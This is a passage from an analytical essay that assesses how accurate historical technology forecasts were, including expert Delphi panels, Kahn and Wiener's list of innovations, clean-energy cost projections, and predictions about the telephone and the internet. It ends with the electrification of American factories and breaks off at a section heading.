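Forecasts about the economy did worst, with a success rate of 18 per cent. This gives the consequence claim little support, because most of these forecasts were not about the economic results of a technology. They gave figures for measures such as national income and trade. In 1979, for instance, a study for the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, expected the Soviet bloc to produce 16 to 20 per cent of the world's output in 2000. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the countries concerned produced about 2 per cent. More than half of the economic forecasts also came from scenario exercises, which generally did worse than trend extrapolation.

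Mullins compared these rates with the 21 per cent she estimated a guesser would achieve by picking a year at random, and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. But her test was weak, showing only that no method did significantly worse than a guesser. Forecasts from expert panels, at 17 per cent, did slightly worse, though the gap was small enough to be chance.

### The events that never happened

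Mullins counted unrealised forecasts as failures in the success rates but left them out of the timing analysis, because they have no signed timing error. They matter most for the speed claim in that analysis, which compares early and late dates.

The effect is easiest to see in experts' forecasts. Mullins analysed 58 of them. In 39 cases the event had not happened when the analysts checked. In the other 19 it had happened, on average 6.26 years earlier than forecast. That average leaves out the 39 cases, so on its own it makes the experts look much too cautious.

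Let n be the number of realised forecasts and m their mean error, and let u be the number of unrealised ones and d the average number of years by which they are overdue so far. The mean error of the whole group is then at least

(n × m + u × d) / (n + u)

With n = 19 and m = −6.26, the realised events came about 119 years earlier than forecast in total, which is about three years for each of the 39 unrealised forecasts. If those 39 were more than about three years overdue on average, the overall error changes sign, and the experts' dates were too early on average.

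The same sum for the other main methods gives even lower thresholds.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Events that happened | Mean signed timing error (years) | Average overdue time that brings the mean to zero (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 58 | 19 | −6.3 | 3.0 |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Models | 107 | 63 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
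| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | +0.6 | already above zero |

Across all methods, 236 of the forecast events had happened, on average one year earlier than forecast, and 187 had not. If those 187 happened a little over a year late on average, the average error across all the events would be zero.

The actual delays were far longer. Most of the forecasts were for 2000 or earlier, and the analysts did most of their checking between 2015 and 2018. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their panel expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984. By 2000, it expected people on Mars, mining on the Moon, power from nuclear fusion and commercial travel by ballistic rocket.

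Nineteen such forecasts, eight due in 1984 and eleven in 2000, had still not come true when Mullins's analysts checked. Each was 16 to 33 years overdue, for a total of about 450 years. Even if every other unrealised forecast in the expert group were counted as exactly on time, including these 19 would change the group's mean error from −6.3 years to about +5.7.

A few of the nineteen may have come true since. The panel expected doctors to be able to correct hereditary defects by molecular engineering by 2000, and British regulators approved the first gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023. It also expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which the analysts took to mean machines that can start and finish complex tasks without being told to. It is debatable whether today's AI agents qualify. If these forecasts have now come true, they did so more than 20 years late.

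The median error avoids the need to put a number on an event that may never happen. It depends only on the order of the errors, and an unrealised forecast was too early however long the wait turns out to be. Of the 58 expert forecasts, 39 were past due, so the median one was too early. In the whole collection, if the 236 events that did happen were split evenly between early and late, at most 118 came sooner than forecast, fewer than the 187 that had not happened.

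#### Why large delays are hard to record

The date of the check also limits how late an event can appear to be. If a forecast made in 1964 predicts an event for 2000, the event can come up to 36 years early. But an analyst who checks in 2018 can record a delay of at most 18 years, because events that have not happened by then are left out.

The 12 forecasts that Mullins removed as outliers, each wrong by more than 23 years, show the imbalance. Nine of the events happened earlier than forecast and three happened later. One of the late ones was automatic translation good enough to help communication around the world. The 1964 panel expected it by 1984, and the analysts dated it to 2009, when Google Translate covered more than 40 languages.

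Some of the early errors look like misunderstandings. In five of the nine early outliers, the event came before the forecast was made. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to carry a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, and the analysts matched this to the bazooka of 1942. The panel presumably knew about the bazooka and had something else in mind. A similar case stayed in the sample. The panel forecast widespread use of "personality-control drugs" by 1984, and the analysts dated this to 1961, when lithium was registered in France. That gave an error of −23 years, although the approval of one drug in one country does not amount to widespread use. About four in ten of the outcomes that Mullins's team checked needed at least moderate interpretation.

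#### Unrealised does not always mean late

Not all the unrealised forecasts support the speed claim. Some were wrong about the direction of change. In the 1970s, NASA's forecasters expected that by 2000 satellites would need to send at least 30 per cent less data to carry out a given set of missions, but the volume of data from satellites grew enormously. Others were about population, not technology. Japan was forecast to have 133 million people in 2000, but its population peaked at about 128 million. Still others may never come true, such as a universal language that evolves through automated communication. Counting the years of delay for such a forecast shows that the event did not come early, but the delay may never end.

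If a forecast was that an existing condition would continue, and the condition ended, Mullins's analysts did not look for a year of realisation. They counted the forecast as unrealised, although it was not late in any useful sense.

So the corrected figures for the whole collection are a poor estimate of how late technologies arrive. The objection applies less to the RAND panel, whose forecasts were mostly about technology. Most of the things it expected that did not arrive were machines or techniques that people have kept trying to build. But these forecasts are about whether something would exist, and only a few cover how widely people would use it.

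### Panels of experts

Gordon and Helmer made their forecasts with the Delphi method, which RAND had developed. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the method in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. The organisers put questions to a panel whose members are anonymous to one another, show the panel a summary of the answers, and ask the same questions again. After several rounds, the average of the final answers becomes the group's forecast. Anonymity is meant to free people to change their minds and to keep a famous or forceful member from swaying the rest.

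Governments later used the method on a large scale. In the early 1990s German researchers translated most of the 1,150 topics in a Japanese survey. According to *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany*, they asked experts how important each development was, when between 1995 and 2020 it would happen, what stood in its way and how much they knew about it. Austria ran its own exercise from 1996 to 1998. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) reports that it had a standard horizon of 15 years, had about 250 experts on its panels, and covered society and culture as well as technology.

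Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used both surveys to examine whether the most knowledgeable people make the best forecasts. The respondents who rated their own knowledge highest were the most optimistic. Those working in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, particularly about whether an innovation would be realised and who would profit from it. Tichy attributed the optimism to the experts' personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is for innovations to be realised and to spread. The optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones (new ways of arranging work).

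These findings fit the planning fallacy experiments, which suggest that people expect to finish their own projects sooner than outsiders expect them to. They also fit the theory that reorganising work takes longer than installing the equipment. But Tichy compared experts only with one another, not with outcomes, so the top experts might have been right and the rest too pessimistic. The dates the surveys asked about have since passed, so someone could now check the forecasts against what happened.

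*The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the estimates that experts gave in a similar British programme in the mid-1990s. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, complained at the time that timetables were exceptionally tight, briefing was inadequate, and panels were pressed to reach conclusions before they had fully analysed the data. Rushed people may fall back on whatever date comes to mind, so any errors in the estimates need not have come from optimism.

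One long-range Delphi exercise did fairly well. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) had proved right, compared with an average of nine for coin tosses. The exercise is unusual because most panels are never asked to predict that something will not happen.

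### Audits with a deadline

Several audits measure only whether something had arrived by a given year. They can show that forecast dates were too early, but not that they were too late, because an event that came 20 years before the deadline still counts as a success.

The best-known collection is the list of 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967), by the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The list includes lasers with many uses, business computers and human hibernation. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews a 2002 assessment of the list by Richard Albright. Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "not yet", to "what were they thinking?". About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average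 rating in the top two grades, which counted as accurate.

Whether 45 per cent is a good score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each item was very likely to arrive before 2000, "usually long before", and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. Against this reading, Kahn and Wiener said elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

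Muehlhauser holds to it mainly because of a second list in the book, of 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called substantially less likely. They described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", meaning a probability between about 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was likelier than those, they must have given each of the 100 a probability of more than 83 per cent. Either way, they expected about twice as many innovations by 2000 as arrived. This is better evidence of dates set too early than a success rate alone, because it compares the outcome with what the forecasters said they expected. But it covers only two forecasters, and many of the items were vague. The judges disagreed most about entries such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

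Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications proved right, against fewer than half in every other field. He attributed the difference to a steady trend of improving performance and falling cost in computers, which forecasters could already see by 1967. That is plausible, but the scoring also favours fast-moving fields. "Pervasive business use of computers" counts as right even if Kahn and Wiener imagined a hundredth of the computers that businesses had by 2000. Errors from exponential growth bias would not show up in such a score.

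*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* gives a much more favorable result, an average score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts in their own fields, so each forecast had between four and ten judges. A weapon or system did not have to be in general use, as long as someone in any technologically developed country had built it and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale or begun to operate it experimentally.

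As with Kahn and Wiener, forecasts about information technology scored highest. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. The three information categories averaged 0.87, and the four physical ones averaged 0.65.

Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption. Armies often put off buying a new weapon until they need it, so the number in service depends on politics as much as on engineering. Their scores therefore measure capability, which the speed claim doesn't cover. They also turned conditional statements into plain ones, so that "possible by 2020 if research goes well" became "available by 2020". That would tend to lower the scores, which makes the 0.76 more impressive. But the judges could give partial credit, and a 25-year deadline is generous when most of the forecast systems were already in development.

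Of these audits, only William Halal's directly concerns adoption. His TechCast project asked experts in what year a technology would reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries. In a 2013 article he reported an average error of "+3/−1 years" for forecasts ten years ahead. Kott and Perconti, who cite the figure, do not explain the signs. If plus means that the technology came later than forecast, the forecast dates tended to be slightly too early. Experts also seem to have judged whether a technology had reached 30 per cent, so the outcomes are partly opinions too.

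Thirty per cent is also only one point on the curve. The forecaster who drew a straight line through the S-curve of the household device put the 30 per cent mark 2.3 years too early and the 70 per cent mark 2.3 years too late. Halal's figure is close to the error that mistake would produce at 30 per cent, and it does not cover when a technology reaches nearly everyone.

| Audit | Forecasts scored | What had to happen | Can it detect dates that were too late? | Result |
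|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | The event, within 30% of the horizon | Yes | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 | The event, within 30% of the horizon | Yes | about 36% |
| Albright | 100 | The innovation exists by 2000 | No | about 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A tested or working system by 2020 | No | average score 0.76 |
| Halal | not stated | 30% adoption in industrialised countries | Yes | average error +3/−1 years |

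Nearly all of these scores concern whether a technology existed or worked, as with the lunar base that nobody built. A few of the 1964 panel's forecasts do mention use, such as teaching machines "in general use" by 1984, which failed because schools largely abandoned the machines in the late 1960s. The audits show that people often expected inventions too soon, but the speed claim is about how fast a technology spreads after it is invented.

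### Energy forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts of clean energy costs have erred in the opposite direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) covers six energy technologies for which both old expert estimates and actual costs were available. It compares costs in 2019 with the expert estimates and with the forecasts that simple models would have made in various past years. The models came closer than the experts, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

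The models rest on two regularities. Under Moore's law, which engineers first noticed in computer chips, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. If cumulative production rises from Q₀ to Q, the cost falls from C₀ to

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

where b measures how fast producers learn. Suppose that each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent. After five doublings the cost is 33 per cent of its starting value, and after eight it is 17 per cent. A forecaster who knows the learning rate exactly but expects five doublings when there are eight will therefore predict a cost twice as high as the real one. Under Wright's law, underestimating adoption leads directly to overestimating cost. Cheaper equipment then sells faster, which makes the first error worse.

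Something like this may have happened. Meng and colleagues attribute the misses to structural change in the energy sector, caused by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Government subsidies, for example, can create demand that forecasters would not expect from earlier trends. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) reports that the standard models of energy and the economy have systematically underestimated how fast renewable technologies would be deployed and overestimated their cost. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, describes many projections as still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

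Experts may keep making the same mistake because of exponential growth bias, but the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason in an interview with Quartz in 2021. He said experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast that a cost will drop by 80 per cent in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. An expert might privately believe the steep forecast and publish a milder one. Gambhir also warned that the fall might not last, since the price of solar panels had risen in early 2021 when polysilicon, their main raw material, became expensive. Quartz added that adoption of renewable energy had lagged behind the fall in cost because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. This can be true even if deployment exceeded the models' forecasts, because those forecasts were so low.

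Experts may do better when asked about things they know instead of future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that a team led by Sievert published in 2024. The researchers asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be adapted to its site. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the predicted ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Overlap is an easier test than accuracy, since a wide range overlaps with almost anything.

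The evidence on clean energy has limits too. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre linked to the study, Meng's team cautions that it examined one period and a group of correlated technologies. A surge in support for clean energy would affect several of the six technologies at once, so they are not six independent cases. Solar power is also a famous success, which is partly why people study old forecasts of it.

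Other energy forecasts were far too early. The 1964 panel forecast fusion power, which has yet to arrive. In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener suspected that fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, would be under construction by the mid-1970s and "widely built in the 1980s and 1990s". Only a few countries ever built one.

Solar panels were already on sale and getting steadily cheaper when experts underestimated them, whereas fusion and breeder reactors had no market and no falling costs to extrapolate. This roughly fits the psychological experiments, which suggest that forecast dates will be too early before a technology is on sale and too late once it is growing fast. But the contrast rests on a few technologies, and it is easy to pick examples that fit. A fair test would sort a large collection of dated forecasts by how far each technology had spread when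 the forecast was made. Mullins sorted her collection by method, subject and horizon, but not by how far the technology had spread.

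## Scored collections of forecasts: were the social effects foreseen?

The audits of inventions provide little evidence of whether people foresaw the social effects of new technologies, and the economic forecasts that Mullins scored mostly concerned measures such as national income. A few researchers have checked predictions of social effects and found many mistakes. Mistakes alone don't support the consequence claim, because people can expect too much social change as well as too little.

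### Predictions of effects failed more often

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true, which is a generous standard because that process can last decades. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about changes in the technologies themselves.

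This could happen whether people are good or bad at foreseeing consequences. A technology usually has to arrive and spread before it has social effects, so a prediction of an effect can fail because the technology never came. Suppose that half of the technologies people predict arrive, and that people are right about the effects of those eight times out of ten. Predictions about technologies then succeed 50 per cent of the time, but predictions about effects succeed only 40 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8). To measure how well people judge consequences, a grader would have to score only predictions about the effects of technologies that did arrive.

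The American sociologist William Ogburn made a mistake of this kind in *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), which considered how aircraft would affect 21 areas of life, from religion to crime. He concluded that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births, because some families would put off having children to afford an aeroplane, as families had done to afford a car. The sociologist Daniel Bell found this astonishing, in a passage reproduced in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*. Ogburn may have been right about how families weigh such purchases against having children, but hardly any families bought an aeroplane.

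Wise also found no significant difference in failure rate between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. This counts against the idea that people generally expect too little change, because if they did, predictions that things would stay the same should have failed more often. But he compared predictions in general, so the result might not hold for social effects alone.

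Forecasters' accuracy was at best weakly related to their general technical knowledge and unrelated to their knowledge of the specific field. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, cite a later study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed. So an engineer's prediction about society doesn't deserve much more trust than anyone else's.

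### What people expected of the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied predictions that people made about the telephone between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War. He published an essay on the subject in 1977, and his 1983 book, *Forecasting the Telephone*, covers 186 predictions.

Many of the telephone forecasts that Pool recorded were about society. Elon University's collection of old predictions about communications includes some of these. People said that the telephone would help democracy and grassroots organisers, let people move out of the cities and work more flexibly, change marketing and politics, alter the way armies fight, and hurt the postal service. This respectable list counts against the idea that nobody foresees social effects.

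It is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because people later said nearly the same things about the internet. If people make the same predictions about every new means of communication, some will come true even if nobody has thought hard about the technology. Some of the predictions are also hard to score. For instance, graders could disagree about whether the telephone spread people out, depending on whether they think of suburbs or of office towers, which would be hard to run without telephones.

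The mistakes went in several directions. Journalists and reformers expected far too much when they predicted that the telephone would defeat crime. Pool noted that neither the telephone's developers nor law enforcement experts had predicted this. William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, expected too little and in 1876 turned down Alexander Graham Bell's patents at a price of $100,000. According to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, And No Sight* (2025), Orton's mistake was to see the world of 1876 too clearly, since his company had more than 7,000 offices and had carried nearly 20 million messages that year.

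Many people expected the telephone to carry news and concerts into homes, and in 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that gained more than 6,000 subscribers. Radio later did this better. A grader could mark the forecast as wrong, because the telephone did not become a broadcasting medium, or as right about the social effect, because people did come to spend their evenings listening to concerts at home.

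Pool concluded that the best forecasters considered the technology and its market together. Bell did this in an 1878 letter from London to the organisers of a new telephone company, describing wires running from houses, shops and factories to a central office that could connect any two of them. Most of the predictions Pool collected included little market analysis.

Pool's advice is sensible, but he drew it from forecasts he already knew were good. Some people who thought about the market got it wrong. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, reportedly said in 1878 that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. To find out how much market analysis helps, one would have to count the people who used it and failed as well as those who succeeded. It is also easier to see how knowing the price of a telephone would help predict who will buy one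 than how it would help predict what telephone calls will do to courtship.

### Futurists who were graded

Professional futurists have sometimes scored their own forecasts, and a few have asked others to check them. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) assessed 107 forecasts about the year 2025 that he had published with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie in the mid-1990s. He did this about halfway through the period, so he could only judge whether each forecast was on course. He judged that four had already come true, eight would do so soon, 71 were on track and 24 needed a boost.

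Hines then asked colleagues at the Association of Professional Futurists to score the same forecasts, and more than a dozen did. The table gives average scores out of five, where a higher score means the forecasts were doing better.

| Category | Colleagues' score | Hines's own score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population trends | 3.93 | 4.13 | +0.20 |
| Automation and information technology | 3.68 | 3.56 | −0.12 |
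| Human health | 3.64 | 4.43 | +0.79 |
| The electronic global village | 3.62 | 4.00 | +0.38 |
| Public issues and values | 3.58 | 4.31 | +0.73 |
| Worldwide tensions | 3.28 | 4.45 | +1.17 |
| Environment and resources | 3.12 | 3.84 | +0.72 |
| Managing our world | 3.04 | 4.50 | +1.46 |
| Less probable developments | 2.89 | 3.13 | +0.24 |

The colleagues gave social forecasts about the same score as technical ones. Public issues and values scored only 0.1 points below information technology and well above environment and resources, which included many forecasts about genetic engineering. This differs from Wise's result, but the categories mix technologies with their effects. Public issues and values, for example, includes forecasts that computers would manage tax filing and that sustainability would become the central idea in environmental management.

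Hines and his colleagues gave similar scores to the forecasts about information technology, but their scores for those about worldwide tensions differed by more than a full point. Hines thought his colleagues were too caught up in current events, but admitted that they could accuse him of ignoring present reality. The comparison suggests that scores for social forecasts depend more on the grader than scores for computing forecasts do. Hines thought the wording was partly to blame, since many of the forecasts contained undefined words like "widespread", "commonplace" and "routine".

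Grading forecasts halfway to their target date can also be too generous. In 2009 Hines rated as on track a forecast that by 2025 people would harvest Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions such as Saudi Arabia. Nobody does this, although 2025 has passed.

Hines compared his figure of 66 per cent on track with a review by Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society. In 1997 Cornish reviewed 34 forecasts published in the society's magazine 30 years earlier and counted 23 as right, or 68 per cent. The two figures measure different things, because a forecast that is on track has not yet come true, though Hines called the match amazingly close. When Hines later graded Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations himself, he found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. A lenient grader who counted the close ones as right would therefore raise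 the score from about half to about three-quarters.

That list provides the closest thing in the older audits to a separate score for social life. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields, including one called Lifestyle. Fewer than half of the Lifestyle forecasts proved right, as in every other field except computers and communication.

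### The early internet collection

The largest collection of predictions about a technology's social effects is probably Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. It contains more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Researchers compiled it in 2003 with funding from Elon and Pew Research, an American polling organisation. They started from a list of 200 "Internet personalities", so the database over-represents people others already thought worth quoting.

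Nobody appears to have scored the database. Janna Quitney Anderson, who wrote a book from the material, wrote in *Why Predictions Matter* that knowing what supporters and sceptics expect of a new technology helps people make policy. Elon University's *Forward 150 / Back 150* invites visitors to judge for themselves the accuracy of a related set of predictions from 2000 to 2006. Journalists have mostly used the database to find curiosities, such as Tim Berners-Lee's hope that his daughter would one day find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet (New Statesman, 2016).

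Book and Frontani studied a smaller set of 244 internet predictions from 1993 to 1995, mainly from the New York Times and Wired magazine. They did not grade the predictions because most were too vague to measure. Instead, they sorted them with a scheme Pool had used for the telephone, which separates statements about how people will use a technology from statements about how society will change as a result. The internet predictions were slightly more often about use than the telephone ones, but the difference was not significant.

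Book and Frontani, unlike Pool, also looked for what the predictions had missed. Only one prediction mentioned spam, and few mentioned advertising. No one predicted the financial crisis of the United States Postal Service or the success of parcel delivery companies. Book and Frontani nevertheless concluded that the successful predictions "far outweigh what is absent". They had not graded the predictions or counted the absences, so they could not have known this.

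Whether an effect was missed also depends on which forecasts one checks. Caslon Analytics quotes the US General Accounting Office as predicting in 1981 that electronic mail would cost two-thirds of postal workers their jobs by 2000. The office anticipated trouble for the post but greatly overestimated it, since the Postal Service had more employees in 2000 than in 1981.

The list of missed effects also changes with time. Elon and Pew surveyed experts four times between 2005 and 2011 about the internet's effects by 2020, and *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed eight of the predictions. In it, Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he now considered the most important part of the story. Book and Frontani's 2002 list of omissions, written when social media barely existed,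 did not include emotion.

Vogels and colleagues did not calculate a score either. They discussed each prediction with one or two experts, several of whom they chose because events had proved them right. The respondents to the original surveys were volunteers, not a random sample. But the answers show several kinds of error. In one survey, 72 per cent of the experts expected the internet to make governments, businesses and other institutions much more efficient and responsive by 2020. The researcher Stephen Downes, who had foreseen such a change, was surprised at how slowly it happened.

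Christine Boese, a digital strategist, made the opposite error. She correctly predicted in 2007–08 that the internet would push people towards extremes, but she underestimated the effect and was greatly surprised by how far it went. Cascio had not foreseen the effect on emotion. He thought that he and many others had been too optimistic, which is different from expecting too little change, because a person can correctly expect the internet to transform society and be wrong only about whether the change would be for the better.

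In the 2009–10 survey, 81 per cent of the experts agreed that the internet would have enhanced human intelligence by 2020. This prediction may be impossible to score. Vogels and colleagues pointed out that intelligence has no standard definition, and that a 2019 research review partly supported both sides.

### Inaccurate or understated

Counting errors in predictions cannot by itself show that forecasters understated social change. Let h be the number of predicted effects that happened, f the number of predicted effects that did not happen (the false alarms), and m the number of important effects that happened although nobody had predicted them (the omissions). A grader who marks a collection of predictions measures accuracy as

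h / (h + f)

Forecasters predicted too few effects if their omissions (effects that happened but weren't predicted) outnumber their false alarms (predicted effects that didn't happen), and too many if the reverse is true. The accuracy score doesn't depend on omissions, so it can't show which is the case. Suppose 40 out of 100 predicted effects came true, which gives 60 false alarms and a score of 40 per cent. With 20 omissions, 60 effects happened and the forecasters expected too much change. With 100 omissions, 140 effects happened and they expected too little.

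Wise's result is about accuracy, so it is compatible with either. Counting omissions would help, but the count depends on how finely the grader divides the effects. The growth of suburbs, for example, could be one missed effect of the car or several.

Forecasts of social effects that did not happen are easy to find. Caslon Analytics has a long list of predictions that now look foolish, and most of those about effects on society predicted too much change. Thomas Edison expected films to make books obsolete and change schools completely within ten years. Richard Gatling hoped in 1877 that his rapid-firing gun would largely do away with the need for large armies, and the chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1908 that atomic power would thaw the poles. The list's predictions of how many people would want a technology are mostly too low. Carl Benz, for example, supposedly said in 1901 that no more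 than a million people could ever learn to be chauffeurs.

The list is weak evidence against the speed claim and the consequence claim, though at face value it contradicts both. People choose such quotations because they are funny, some may not be genuine, and quotations cannot show which effects forecasters failed to mention.

*What we got wrong*, a review of foresight by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), examined only events that forecasters had expected but that did not happen. It deliberately excluded events they had missed, such as the Arab Spring and Brexit. One reason for the failed forecasts was that people overestimated the issues of their own day and projected them into the future. This habit could produce both kinds of error at once, because forecasters would give too much attention to familiar problems and none to new ones.

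Some false alarms may also have been useful warnings. According to the encyclopedia article *Prediction*, sociologists commonly hold that social predictions are less certain than physical ones, because people can react to a prediction and change the outcome. If someone predicts that a technology will cause a disaster and a government prevents it, a grader will mark the prediction wrong. A prediction can also help bring about what it describes. Anderson wrote that Pool expected computer networks to become open and freewheeling unless regulators interfered, and that Pool's work influenced people deciding how much freedom to allow on the internet. Few researchers have tried to measure how often predictions change outcomes.

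Graders who know what happened can also more easily read a vague sentence as a hit. Even with the outcome known, it is difficult to say what a technology caused. Pool wrote that "postdiction is almost as hard as prediction". There is also usually nothing to compare a score with. Muehlhauser made this point about Kahn and Wiener's list, since nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were.

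In a fairer test, historians who had not read the old forecasts would list a technology's largest effects and roughly how large each was. Other people, who had not seen that list, would record what each forecaster expected, including forecasts of no change. Comparing the two records would measure false alarms and omissions on the same terms. Pool came closest to this, but he did not examine the effects that nobody had predicted.

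## Electricity: forecasts, adoption and effects

Economists who argue that an important invention can take decades to raise productivity usually cite electricity. Thomas Edison opened the first commercial power station in the United States, at Pearl Street in New York, in September 1882. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, it began with 59 customers. Electric motors were driving factory machinery a year later, but the great rise in American manufacturing productivity did not come until the 1920s. There are good records of how electricity spread and of some of what people expected of it, so the two can be compared.

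### How fast electricity spread

According to *The System Builders*, a set of slides for a history course, 8 per cent of American homes had electricity in 1907, 16 per cent in 1912 and 34.7 per cent in 1920. In 1940, when the census first asked about lighting, 78.7 per cent of occupied homes had electric lights. Farms lagged far behind towns. Cooke's *Electrifying the Countryside* (1935) reported that only a tenth of American farms had service from a central power station at the 1930 census. Cooke blamed the power companies, which he said treated farmers as small household customers and so saw little reason to extend lines to them.

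Homes with electricity also used more and more of it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* puts residential consumption at 910 million kilowatt-hours in 1912 and 3,190 million in 1920. Consumption thus grew to three and a half times its 1912 level, while the share of homes with electricity only doubled. Between 1930 and 1970 consumption rose about 40-fold. About two-thirds of homes already had electricity in the early 1930s, and the number of homes roughly doubled over the period, so most of the increase came from each home using more. Even a perfect forecast of the share of homes with electricity would have been little help in predicting how much electricity people would use.

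Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, gives the share of horsepower driving factory machines that came from electric motors. The table shows this share alongside his indexes of manufacturing output per hour worked and per unit of capital, which both start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
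| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Motors supplied half of factory power by about 1918, but most of the gain in productivity came afterwards.

### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and the shorter shafts to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft, whatever order the work went in. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop every machine in a room, and if the engine broke, the whole factory could stop.

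The first factory owners to use electricity for power replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but its workers and machines stayed where they were.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, a system called group drive. They could then stop one department without stopping the others, and they typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. The coal saved was usually worth less than 1 per cent of the cost of a product, because fuel usually made up only half a per cent to 3 per cent of that cost.

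The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could now place machines in the order work passed between them. With no belts overhead, they could run travelling cranes anywhere in the building and let in more light. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Roofs and walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could build lighter buildings, often with a single storey.

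Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, was expensive to install. A motor that drives a group of machines can be sized for their average load, because they rarely all work hard at once, but a motor that drives one machine has to be sized for that machine's peak load. Total motor capacity was often five to seven times as large with unit drive as with group drive.

Manufacturers also had to wait for redesigned machines and cheaper electricity. Toolmakers built their machines to run from belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan was calling for a complete redesign. A 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but steam turbines and larger networks then allowed utilities to supply electricity for less than factories could generate it. By 1919 purchased power ran 57 per cent of factory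 motor capacity.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner lost money by scrapping a working steam plant, so the full benefits came only when firms built new plants, which they did in large numbers in the 1920s. Redesigning a plant is also the kind of unrecorded investment that produces the productivity J-curve, so official figures may have understated the early gains.

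### How much of the 1920s rise came from electricity

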